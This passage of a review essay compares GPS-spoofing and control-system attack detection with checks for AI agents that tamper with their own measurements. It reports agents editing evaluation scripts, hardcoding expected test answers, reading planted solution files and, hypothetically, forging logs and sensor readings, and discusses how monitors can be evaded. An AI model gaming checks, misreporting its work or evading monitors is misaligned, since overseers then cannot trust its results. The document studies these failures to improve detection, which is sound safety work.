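Another reason for caution is that the whole result comes from simulation, and Tanıl and colleagues averaged over only 20 random samples of the tracking error. Because each sample gave a calculated probability instead of a hit or miss, 20 samples can produce a figure as small as one in a billion. But they may leave out rare cases that contribute much of the risk, and the plotted curves became visibly irregular as the tracking error grew. The filter had also been running on genuine signals and had settled before the attack began. The risk was lower when the attack started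 after the monitor, and the calculation might understate the risk when the attack started first. The researchers left that case to later work.

### Exposing the spoofer's tracking error

The same group later designed a monitor that exploits this weakness by detecting the spoofer's tracking error, even before the spoofer starts pulling the aircraft off course. The monitor converts each set of innovations into a disagreement in position, because tracking error appears in position, and sums the squares. A likelihood-ratio argument shows that, under the designers' assumptions, no other test detects more spoofing at the same false-alarm rate.

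A simplified version with one dimension shows how it works. Suppose the disagreement in position normally has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the spoofer's tracking error adds a variance of $\sigma_t^2$. The monitor divides each squared disagreement by $\sigma^2$ and adds up $N$ of them. The average of the sum rises from

$$N \quad\text{to}\quad N(1+\delta), \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma^2}$$

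while its normal scatter is $\sqrt{2N}$. Measured against that scatter, the rise is $\delta\sqrt{N/2}$, so it keeps growing as the monitor takes in more updates. If both standard deviations are 10 centimetres, then $\delta = 1$. The table shows the calculated chance of missing the spoofer in this invented case, with one false alarm allowed in 100,000 tests and two updates a second.

| Updates added up | Duration | Chance of missing the spoofer |
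|---|---|---|
| 1 | single test | 99.8% |
| 120 | 1 minute | about 8% |
| 360 | 3 minutes | less than one in a million |

The designers' simulated airliner did better because precise carrier-phase measurements made its normal disagreements smaller. With a tracking error of 10 centimetres, the chance of a miss became negligible in less than a minute, even when the error changed slowly, with a correlation time of 40 seconds. Slowly changing errors generally took longer to detect. Replacing the aircraft's inertial sensors with car-grade ones hardly affected the detection of a 10-centimetre error. The designers, who have also tested the monitor on real satellite and inertial data, conclude that the worry about slow attacks on inertial checks can largely be dismissed.

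Their conclusion depends on the spoofer being outside the aircraft and having to track it, and on the normal variance being known. The sum rises by the same formula as it does for the misjudged variance that Quartararo and Langel warned about, with $\delta$ in place of 0.04, so a monitor that responds only to extra variance cannot distinguish a small tracking error from a slightly wrong model. Over three minutes at two updates a second, a 4% mistake in the variance raises the sum by only about half its normal scatter. That does limited harm, but a tracking error that added 4% to the variance would be equally hard to notice.

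The monitor's chance of missing an attack also cannot be calculated during a flight, because it depends on the spoofer's tracking error, which is unknown. Its designers therefore combine it with solution separation, which supplies a protection level. The inertial-only solution has to run for as long as the tracking-error monitor needs to catch a slow attack. A more accurate spoofer takes longer to catch, which makes the protection level larger. The protection level therefore depends on an assumption about the quality of the spoofer's equipment.

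A spoofer could also have direct access to the vehicle. Broumandan and Lachapelle mention a spoofer who can reach the receiver's antenna, block the genuine signals and feed in false ones, and they note that researchers rarely discuss this case. Someone with that much access could also carry instruments on board, and might then measure the vehicle's motion about as well as its own sensors do.

### Slow drift at sea

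Bhatti and Humphreys had this kind of access in June 2013, when they tested a GPS spoofer aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. A separate antenna received genuine GPS signals, so they knew the yacht's true position throughout.

Ships commonly check GPS against dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the compass heading and the speed through the water. That speed doesn't include the movement of the water itself, so navigators estimate the current from the gap between dead reckoning and GPS. A false GPS position that drifts slowly sideways therefore looks like a change in the current.

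In the first stage of the test, the false position drifted sideways at half a metre per second. The captain steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the ship off its route in the opposite direction. The drift increased to 2 metres per second after the ship was 200 metres off course.

The researchers later ran the recorded data through their own detector, which compared GPS with dead reckoning every 250 seconds. They had calculated that, with an alert limit of 200 metres, the worst attack would succeed about 90% of the time. The slow stage did put the ship 200 metres off course without raising an alarm. After the drift became faster, the detector raised an alarm before the error reached 700 metres for four of the five test timings they tried. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they had to assume a constant 15 knots through the water, which makes this an imperfect test of the detector.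 But it clearly shows that a crew can steer a ship off course while its instruments show it on track.

If the detector compares positions too often, each new disagreement is small enough for the ocean current to explain, but if it waits too long, the spoofer can finish between two tests. For an alert limit of 3 kilometres and one false alarm a month, even the best interval, about 100 minutes, let the worst attack succeed 67% of the time. The risk fell close to zero only for alert limits of 7 kilometres or more, which might suit the open sea but not a harbour entrance. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using the navigation sensors common on ships could reliably catch a subtle attack in time.

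The yacht was vulnerable mainly because its reference allowed large disagreements in normal use, not because the spoofer knew the true position. The detector allowed for a satellite error of 6 metres and for unknown currents. A tracking error of 10 centimetres would have raised the expected variance by less than 0.03%, so the check that works on an airliner would have found almost nothing.

### When the adversary also moves the system

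A GPS spoofer changes what a vehicle measures and can steer it only through the pilot's or autopilot's response. Some adversaries can also reach the actuators, such as motors, valves and rudders, that carry out a controller's commands. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) review how control engineers measure vulnerability to attack. They note that researchers commonly assume an adversary can alter the sensor readings or the commands to the actuators, but not both. An adversary who can alter both, and who knows the system completely, can carry out a covert attack. Such an attack is provably undetectable because the adversary can calculate how its interference changes the readings and remove that change, so the detector receives the readings an undisturbed system would have sent.

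*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes what an attacker must know to carry out two kinds of attack. A covert attack requires a full model of the physical system, its controller and its detector, while a replay attack, which repeats old readings, requires no model. The Stuxnet worm used replay against Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. It drove the centrifuges at destructive speeds while showing operators a loop of 21 seconds of earlier readings, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016).

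Satchidanandan and Kumar study a defence that deliberately keeps the adversary ignorant. They consider a sensor that knows the system and the rule for choosing commands. The sensor can ignore the real system, simulate one of its own and report the results, and no test of the reports alone will reveal the substitution. The actuator therefore adds a small secret random input $e_t$ to each command $u_t$:

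$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b(u_t + e_t) + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the system, $w_t$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ are known constants. An honest sensor reports readings $z_t$ equal to $x_t$, so its reports contain the effect of the secret input. The actuator checks this by calculating

$$r_t = z_{t+1} - a z_t - b u_t$$

and then $r_t - b e_t$, which removes the secret input as well.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the secret input $e_t$ contributes 0.25. Honest readings $r_t$ then have a variance of 1.25, which falls to 1 when the secret input is subtracted. An adversary who invents the readings can choose the variance $v$ of the simulated noise but does not know $e_t$, so subtracting the secret input raises the variance to $v + 0.25$. Matching the honest variance before subtraction requires $v = 1.25$, but matching it afterward requires $v = 0.75$, so the invented readings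 cannot pass both tests.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove more generally that if a dishonest sensor passes both tests indefinitely, the long-run average squared distortion it adds must be zero, however it chooses its readings. In a stable system, the long-run average squared difference between the reported and true states is then also zero. The proof requires a correct linear model and an honest actuator that keeps its input secret, and a real test runs for only a limited time. The secret input also disturbs the system slightly, even when nobody is attacking.

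### An agent that knows its own actions

An AI agent may be harder to detect than a spoofer, though this is an inference from work on navigation and control, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents. Defenders can detect a distant spoofer because it doesn't know how the target moves in response to disturbances such as gusts of wind or the small bumps in the road that Clements and colleagues used. An agent that acts on the system it reports on may have that information. A coding agent writes the program that its tests measure, and the agent in charge of the vaccine trucks gave the orders. Each has information about its own actions and can often observe the consequences directly.

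If such an agent can also alter the measurements, it resembles the covert attacker more than the spoofer. A secret random input would also help less, because the agent is the actuator and would see any secret added to its commands. The input would have to enter the system somewhere the agent could not see, and the proof for dishonest sensors does not cover an actuator that may be dishonest.

The inference has limits because very few agents have complete knowledge of the system they act on. The trucks agent could not know how tired each driver was, and a coding agent can't know the result of a test it has never seen. A reference that the agent can neither reach nor predict could still contradict its report. But when the exaggeration is small, the vaccine trucks case seems closer to the yacht than to the airliner. Fatigue readings and honest rest logs already disagree somewhat, as GPS and dead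 reckoning do in a real current, so a log that slightly overstates the rest could go undetected.

There is also no reason to expect an agent's corruption to be small unless a check deters large corruption. Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption of small corruption because their own examples, such as the robot in the shower, violate it. A spoofer keeps the false position close to the true one because a monitor may notice a jump. Only a working monitor would limit the size of a reward sensor's error, so a designer cannot assume that limit when calculating how well the monitor will perform.

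An agent may also learn what a monitor will not flag. Tanıl and colleagues conservatively assumed that their spoofer knew the aircraft's error statistics exactly, but this assumption could be realistic for an agent that has trained against its monitor many times. When Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a tampering detector, the agent learned to evade it, so a missed-detection rate measured before such training may be a poor estimate of the rate afterwards.

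## Checking an agent's reported score against a separately computed one

A small exaggeration is hard to catch when the second measurement is imprecise, as it was on the yacht. But many AI agents work for a score that a program calculates, and a developer can run an untouched copy of that program on the agent's finished work. The two scores should match, so in principle even a tiny difference reveals a problem. This is the closest analogy in AI practice to the inertial check.

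### Recomputing the score with untouched code

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built such a check for agents that do machine-learning engineering. These agents edit a training program, run it, look at the resulting model's score on test data, and try again. The evaluation program that calculates the score is often in the same folder as the code the agent is supposed to improve, so the agent can raise the score by changing the evaluation program, which Atinafu and Cohen call evaluator tampering. The agent can also cause what they call leakage by giving the training program access to the test data, so that the model learns the answers in advance.

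The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables of data, recognising what small photographs show, and classifying sentences as positive or negative. Two small open language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, acted as the agents. In each run, the researchers' software checked the hash of the evaluation program, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. It also logged the files that the training program opened and compared the reported score with a "true" score from a reference program.

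The researchers repeated the runs under four sets of rules, or trust regimes. They tested scripted attacks designed to use both routes, and ordinary agents told only to improve the score. They did 120 scripted runs and 240 ordinary ones for each model under each regime. The results were the same for both models.

| Trust regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
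|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed to training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection blocked one route but had no effect on the other. The ordinary agents tried to change the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to reach the test data.

That 50% rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Any edit to the evaluation program counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The ordinary runs also used two styles of agent in equal numbers, so if one style always edited the evaluator and the other never did, both models would show a rate of exactly half. Both models are also far less capable than current agents. The result for the locked evaluator is more reliable because it follows from the design. The score comes from a copy outside the agent's folder, so editing the version inside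 doesn't change it.

Comparing the two scores cannot reveal leakage, because leakage inflates both. If a model has learned the test answers, the original evaluator and an untouched copy of it will give the model the same high score on the same data, even if nobody has tampered with the original. Only the file log detected leakage, and Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that the log can miss files opened by a separate program.

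The researchers also ran a control agent that changed nothing. With everything open, the reported and true scores still differed in 11 of its 240 runs. Atinafu and Cohen suggest that noise in the benchmark or small differences between copies of the data caused the mismatches. The cause is unclear, because the scores could also have differed when only the test data was closed, but they never did. Counting every mismatch as tampering would have given a false-alarm rate of 4.6% with everything open, thousands of times the one in 100,000 used in the navigation examples.

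Atinafu and Cohen avoided this by calling a mismatch inconclusive unless the hash or the file log also showed something wrong. With that rule, the control runs produced no false alarms. However, an agent that edits nothing cannot change the evaluator's hash, so these runs were an easy test. They provide no evidence about how the rule would treat an agent that fixes a bug in the evaluation program.

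The experiment also never compared a freely reported score with a fully independent one. When the evaluator was open, the reference program was also in the agent's folder, where the agent could edit it. When the evaluator was locked, the system used the outside copy's score as the reported score, so the two could not differ. Tampering therefore fell to zero because the system replaced the suspect score, not because it compared the two scores.

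### Recomputing the score on fresh data

Leakage and similar shortcuts become visible when the second score comes from data that the agent has never seen. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial prediction tasks in which the public test data contains a shortcut that a hidden test set lacks. In one task, the agent has to write a program that predicts a number $y$ from 50 features $x$:

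$$y = \beta^{\mathsf T} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term is a pattern that a program can learn. The second, $b_e$, is an offset specific to the data's source, such as a user or device, and is unrelated to the features. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so a program can look up each source's offset and predict almost perfectly. The hidden set has new sources, so the program can't look up their offsets. An untouched evaluator would compute the same public score, but the program would score lower on the hidden set.

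Two language models read the record of each run and classified the run as reward hacking or not. In the two tasks that required a numerical prediction, the typical error was larger on the hidden set by a median of 1.005 in the runs classified as hacking and 0.012 in the others. But 72.4% of those other runs also did at least slightly worse on the hidden set, so an alarm that went off at any shortfall would flag most of them. The alarm needs to go off only when the gap exceeds a threshold, as it does in navigation.

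Figures on how far two scores disagree in apparently honest work are what a designer needs to set such a threshold. But the judges had seen the hidden-set scores when they classified the runs, so the size of the gap helped decide which group a run went into. Prasad and colleagues describe the result as a check that the labels make sense, not as independent validation.

### Hidden tests, judges and edited files

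For ordinary programming, the second score usually comes from tests that the developer hides from the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting reward hacking. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, with ten minutes for each. The agent worked in a folder that contained test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit both. The researchers hid 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten.

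A second detector flagged any change to the test files. For the third, language models acting as judges read the problem and the agent's final program, then classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a heuristic. A heuristic is a program that gives the right answer for many inputs without solving the problem in general. A person reviewed every case that any detector flagged.

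On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected test answers into its program in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did so, but it modified the test script in 0.7% of cases. Claude Code also produced heuristics for 20.7% of the problems. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. On these, the three agents wrote in expected answers in 44%, 33% and 22% of cases. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but faulty tests clearly made hacking more common.

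Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and then failed a hidden one. The reviewers classed seven of these as reward hacks and three as heuristics. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. The published percentages imply that four more reward hacks passed both the visible and hidden tests, so the hidden tests caught seven of the 11 hacks that passed the visible ones. In one of the four missed hacks, Gemini had edited the test script but its program was correct anyway, so there was no false result for a second score to reveal.

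GPT-5, acting as a judge, missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programs. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests improve on them only minimally. Both of the judge's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case, and the judge did not see the test cases. But the miss rate is based on only about a dozen hacks. The reviewers also only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged, so a hack that evaded all three methods would usually have been counted as honest.

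The check for edited files caught Gemini's change to the test script. It also caught five cases in which Gemini deleted the script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. An edited file proves that the agent used its access to the measurement, but the score may still be right.

Judges have done less well on larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating, two Claude models caught 86–89% of cheating on short contest problems but only 42–50% in larger bodies of code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 human-verified records of agents' work. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Hacks that depended on the meaning of the task were harder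 to detect than those visible in the form of the code.

A judge is also not fully independent, because it reads text the agent wrote, which could influence it. Gabor and colleagues count avoiding this influence as an advantage of hidden tests, which only run the program.

### Why more tests of the same kind add little

*EvilGenie* chose its hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones. Suppose a problem has 24 visible tests and 10 hidden ones, and a faulty program gives the wrong answer on a share $p$ of such tests. The chance that it passes all the visible tests is $(1-p)^{24}$, and the chance that it then fails at least one hidden test is $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

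| Share of wrong answers, $p$ | Passes all 24 visible tests | Hidden tests then expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 29% | 40% |
| 1% | 79% | 10% |

The hidden tests are very good at catching the worst program, but the visible tests would nearly always have caught it already. The hidden tests add little against the program most likely to get through. If that program fails only on a kind of input missing from the whole test set, more tests from the set won't expose it. This happened three times with Claude Code, whose heuristics passed both the visible and hidden tests because the contest's test cases were badly distributed.

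The calculation does not apply to a program that has memorised the visible answers, because such a program can pass every visible test and still fail most others. Hidden tests from the same set are good at catching memorisation but poor at catching a mistake that the whole set allows.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, therefore used hidden tests of a different kind. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The researchers define the gap as

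$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Nearly all the agents' programs scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. For the largest tasks, the gap reached 100 percentage points.

In one extreme case, the agent's task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent produced a table of stored answers that scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that had scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent discarded the compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

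More often, the failure involved no deliberate exploit. In a database task, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and one program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not work together. The gap between the two pass rates reflects any shortfall that the visible tests miss, including ordinary incompetence, although Zhao and colleagues call it a measure of reward hacking. The cause may not matter to a user, since the software fails either way, but showing that an agent tampered with a measurement would require other evidence, such as the file log in *RewardHackingAgents*. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct, because the hidden tests are finite too.

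### Planting loopholes whose use can be recorded

All of these studies had to decide afterwards which runs were dishonest, and some of those decisions were doubtful. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid part of the problem by planting the loopholes themselves. A layer of software sits between the agent and its task and handles every action. For each planted loophole, the designers write a function

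$$h(o, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

which equals 1 if the action $a$, taken after the agent has observed $o$, uses that loophole. No judge has to interpret the run.

They applied this to 21 text-based games with four kinds of loophole. In single-player games, the agent could find the hidden solution or exploit a planted bug in the rules program. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or add to them. The 12 language models used the loopholes at an average rate of 17.2%. The rate was highest for the bugs, at 34.8%, and lowest for adding to the opponent's instructions, at 3.8%. It rose as the game became harder in most of the models and games they tested for this.

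*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. The researchers put a folder with each task's solution and tests where the agent could find it, and installed software that recorded any access to those files. Without a warning, agents opened the files in 22.7% to 47.7% of runs, depending on the model. When the instructions forbade reading the folder, the rate was zero for three of the five models, 4.5% for GLM-5.2 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

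Roth and colleagues describe this method as sound but not complete, because every flag records a real access but the software detects only the use of planted loopholes. They therefore treat their rates as lower limits on reward hacking. That holds only if every access counts as hacking. The earlier paper acknowledges that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and the note in the planted folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and then told the user it had done so. The rates under an explicit ban are easier to interpret.

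A recorded access also does not mean the score is false, since a copied solution can be correct. Most of the planted loopholes are therefore shortcuts that cross-checking the result could not catch. The bugs in the games are an exception, because the game can record a win that a correct copy of the rules would reject.

How often a model uses one kind of loophole is also a poor predictor of how often it uses another. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two of the other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and on at most 2% in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

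Planted loopholes are useful to someone designing a cross-check mainly because they supply cases with a known answer, much as the altered recordings did in the Austin road tests. A developer could run a detector on many such cases and count how many it missed. The two papers instead use planted loopholes to compare models and instructions.

### How far the comparison with navigation goes

A developer who recomputes a score exactly doesn't need most of the navigators' statistics. A program run twice on the same input should normally give the same output, so there is no drift to model or expected spread to estimate. The control runs still had 11 unexplained mismatches, but a developer can investigate a mismatch and remove its cause, which a navigator cannot do with gyroscope noise.

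This comparison is simple, but it gives no graded bound on the error. If the two scores agree, the undetected error is zero when only the evaluation program can be false, but agreement sets no limit on the error when the test data may also have leaked. A protection level lies between these extremes because it allows for a reference that is sound but imprecise.

The two fields also use a good reference differently. An inertial position drifts, so a navigator still needs the satellites and has to keep comparing the two. A developer who can reliably recompute a score can use the recomputed score as the reward, as the locked regimes did. Comparing it with the agent's version then mainly shows what the agent tried to do.

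Scores from fresh data or from a different kind of test are closer to the inertial case, because they can disagree with the first score even when nobody has cheated. The genuine compiler in *SpecBench* had a gap of 10 points. Setting an alarm threshold would require the distribution of such gaps in work known to be honest from evidence other than the gap itself, and none of these papers reports it.

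All of these checks need a result that someone can recompute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures passing the tests separately from solving the problem, and it uses arithmetic puzzles because a computer can check the answers. According to its abstract, true rewards are "often expensive or impossible to compute". No program can recompute whether the drivers of the vaccine trucks rested last night. A second measurement of their rest would have to come from another imperfect sensor, and the designer of the check would again need to know how far the two sensors' readings differ without tampering.

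## Tampering in which every measurement agrees

Suppose the agent in charge of the vaccine trucks had made the fatigue sensors transmit readings that matched its forged rest log, instead of switching them off. The sensors and the log would agree even though the drivers were exhausted. No threshold would catch this, because there would be no disagreement to detect. Satellite receivers face the same problem when a spoofer sends signals that are consistent with one another, and navigators respond by adding a measurement that the spoofer cannot affect. Some AI safety researchers have looked for such a measurement in the calculations an AI model makes when it predicts what the sensors will show.

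### A diamond that only looks safe

The idea comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system operates the many devices in the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

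Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the thief out, while another might let the thief in and tamper with the camera. If both lead to the same video, the search ranks them equally, even though only one saves the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras that watch one another. They think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

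Their alternative relies on the predictor being accurate. If the diamond will be gone and the camera will show it anyway, the predictor can forecast that picture reliably only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Such information, which shapes a model's calculations but does not appear in its output, is latent knowledge. To elicit it, the developers would train an extra output, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

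People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two reporters that could result from training on these answers. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. Both give the same answers in situations that people understand, so developers cannot tell from this training which one they have. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when developers need a correct answer from the reporter.

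A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, concentrates on the narrower task of separating forecasts in which the diamond really stays from forecasts in which someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. Researchers can use examples to test a method for sorting these forecasts.

### Real and fake positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) reports the first experiments on this kind of tampering. Each example has a text $x$ describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and a true outcome $y$, which is 1 if the desired result occurred and 0 otherwise.

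The trusted set contains only simple cases, in which overseers can be sure that nobody has tampered. Every measurement in it equals $y$. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. An untrusted example whose measurements are all 1 is a real positive if $y$ is also 1 and a fake positive if $y$ is 0.

A developer might get two such sets by first training an AI to imitate people, whose actions overseers understand, and then training it for reward until its behaviour becomes hard to understand. The detector's designer would have the texts and measurements from both stages but would know the true outcomes only for the first stage.

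The experiments follow the same rule. The researchers withheld the true outcomes of the untrusted examples from the detectors and used them only for scoring and for training a comparison model. A detector gives each example a number $s(x)$, and its score is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen fake one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{real}}) > s(x_{\text{fake}})\big)$$

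AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks the examples, without requiring anyone to choose an alarm threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Four artificial datasets

The diamond dataset turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and two blocks of code, a protector and a robber, act on it. Three measurements check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector alters the shine and printed-contents measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The researchers wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 for hard ones.

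In the generated stories, a fictional AI has to make a certain profit by a deadline, and the story ends after the AI explains its plan. GPT-4 produces the measurements by predicting what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. It also supplies the true outcome by judging whether the money would really be in the account. In a fake positive, the AI might plan to forge the website and the records. The untrusted stories also include AIs that do make the money, but by hacking or forgery, so suspicious words alone do not reveal whether the money is really there.

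The text properties dataset is more contrived. A language model rewrites a passage according to a list of conditional instructions, and the outcome of interest is whether the last condition holds. If it does, the model adds positive emotion, predictions and a reference to a film, and the measurements check for these three. Other conditions can trigger similar additions, which produces fake positives.

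In the function correctness dataset, the task is to determine whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its test results. One fake positive is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes when the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that developers will soon face. But the tests in this example fail to cover the mistake, and nobody has interfered with them, so it resembles the faulty programs that passed hidden tests more than a forged log.

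| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | about 420 | about 500 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | about 1,330 | about 110 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | about 11,400 | about 5,100 |

The tampering in these experiments came from the researchers' templates and GPT-4's stories, not from an AI system that chose to tamper, and the detectors only had to recognise it.

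### Looking for tampering inside the predictor

Every method starts from a language model, and most first train it to predict the measurements from the text. The models ranged from 350 million parameters for the diamond programs to 7 billion for the text properties. After a model processes an example, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Training a probe adjusts only these weights and leaves the language model fixed.

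The simplest baseline trains the whole model on the trusted set, where the measurements are known to be right. The model may learn to recognise the diamond, but it could equally learn to recognise that all the sensors report a diamond, since the two always coincide in the trusted set. Another baseline uses the measurement predictor unchanged, in case it assigns lower probabilities to fake positives than to real ones. A third method uses the trusted set to train only a probe on the predictor's internal state.

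Probing for evidence of tampering relies on cases in which the measurements disagree, but uses them as training examples rather than as alarms. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, then apply it to cases in which all the sensors report success. They hope that complete tampering leaves much the same traces in the predictor's internal state as partial tampering.

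Dirtiness probing looks for unusual cases by training a probe to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, both real and fake. The labels do not show which untrusted positives are fake, so the method works only if fake positives are more unusual than real ones and the probe is more confident that they are untrusted.

Another method removes the measurement signal before probing. Let $d$ be the average internal state for untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, minus the average for the other untrusted examples. Scaling $d$ to length 1 gives $\hat d$, and the method replaces each internal state $z$ with

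$$\pi(z) = z - \langle z, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$$

where $\langle z, \hat d\rangle$ is the size of $z$ in the direction $\hat d$. After this subtraction, no probe can read from the untrusted examples whether all their measurements are positive. A new probe trained on the trusted set then has to use something else, which might be the diamond. Roger and colleagues call this probing after concept erasure, or PACE.

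Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement using all the examples, but it learns to predict whether every measurement is positive using a set that leaves out the untrusted examples where they all are. Training therefore never teaches it to predict that every measurement is positive because of tampering. If the model works out whether the diamond is there and bases its other predictions on that, its prediction of whether every measurement is positive might come to depend only on whether the diamond is there.

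### Results on each dataset

The researchers compared these methods with a model trained on the true outcomes. No real overseer could train such a model, but its score is a rough upper limit on how well a detector could do with the same information.

| Dataset | Methods that did better than the simple baselines | Comparison with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Evidence of tampering, dirtiness, PACE, exclusion fine-tuning | The paper gives conflicting accounts |
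| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering did best, then dirtiness and PACE | Ceiling nearly perfect, best method well below it |
| Text properties | Evidence of tampering, dirtiness | Best method well below it |
| Function correctness | None | Large gap |

On the diamond programs, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A score of 0.93 means that the detector ranks a fake positive above a real one in about one pair out of 14. According to the paper's results section, no method came close to the ceiling on these programs, but according to its summary table, four did. The closing discussion describes the methods as almost matching the ceiling on both the diamond programs and the stories, which also conflicts with the detailed account of the stories. The safer reading is the abstract's more limited claim that the methods beat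 simple baselines on most datasets but did not reach maximum performance.

We can estimate a detector's error rates from its ranking score if we assume that the numbers it gives to real and fake positives follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A score of 0.93 then means the two averages are 2.1 standard deviations apart, and the threshold determines how often the detector flags real positives and how often it misses fake ones.

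| Fake positives let through | Real positives rejected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 98.5% | 0.001% |

At the false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 from the navigation examples, used in the last row, the detector is almost useless. But a developer choosing training examples can accept losing good ones. About a fifth of the untrusted diamond examples with all-positive measurements are fake, and the threshold in the first row would reduce that share to about 2%. Roger and colleagues have this use in mind, and they accept that some tampering will get through as long as training does not systematically reward it and later rounds can reduce it towards zero.

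The researchers also showed that a designer can choose the threshold without knowing any true outcomes. They fitted two overlapping normal distributions to the detector's numbers, treated the lower one as the fakes, and chose a threshold meant to let 5% of those through. The two best probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They expect this to be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters.

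The diamond scores leave out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one sensor would have reported it as present even if it were gone. These cases make up half of the generated data. The researchers excluded them from the test because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would disagree about them, although either would discourage an agent from tampering. The scores therefore don't measure how often a probe would reject these real successes.

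The probes behind the diamond result did about as well on programs built from action templates missing from their training data. Replacing the programs' keywords with random letters also made little difference, which suggests that the result did not depend on what the model already knew about programming. With a weaker family of models, however, performance fell and varied widely depending on which templates the researchers had left out of the training data.

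Exclusion fine-tuning works on these programs, but the explanation for it has less support. When the researchers dropped the part of the training meant to preserve the individual measurement predictions, the score was 0.90 instead of 0.89, so the method probably doesn't work for the reason that led its designers to try it.

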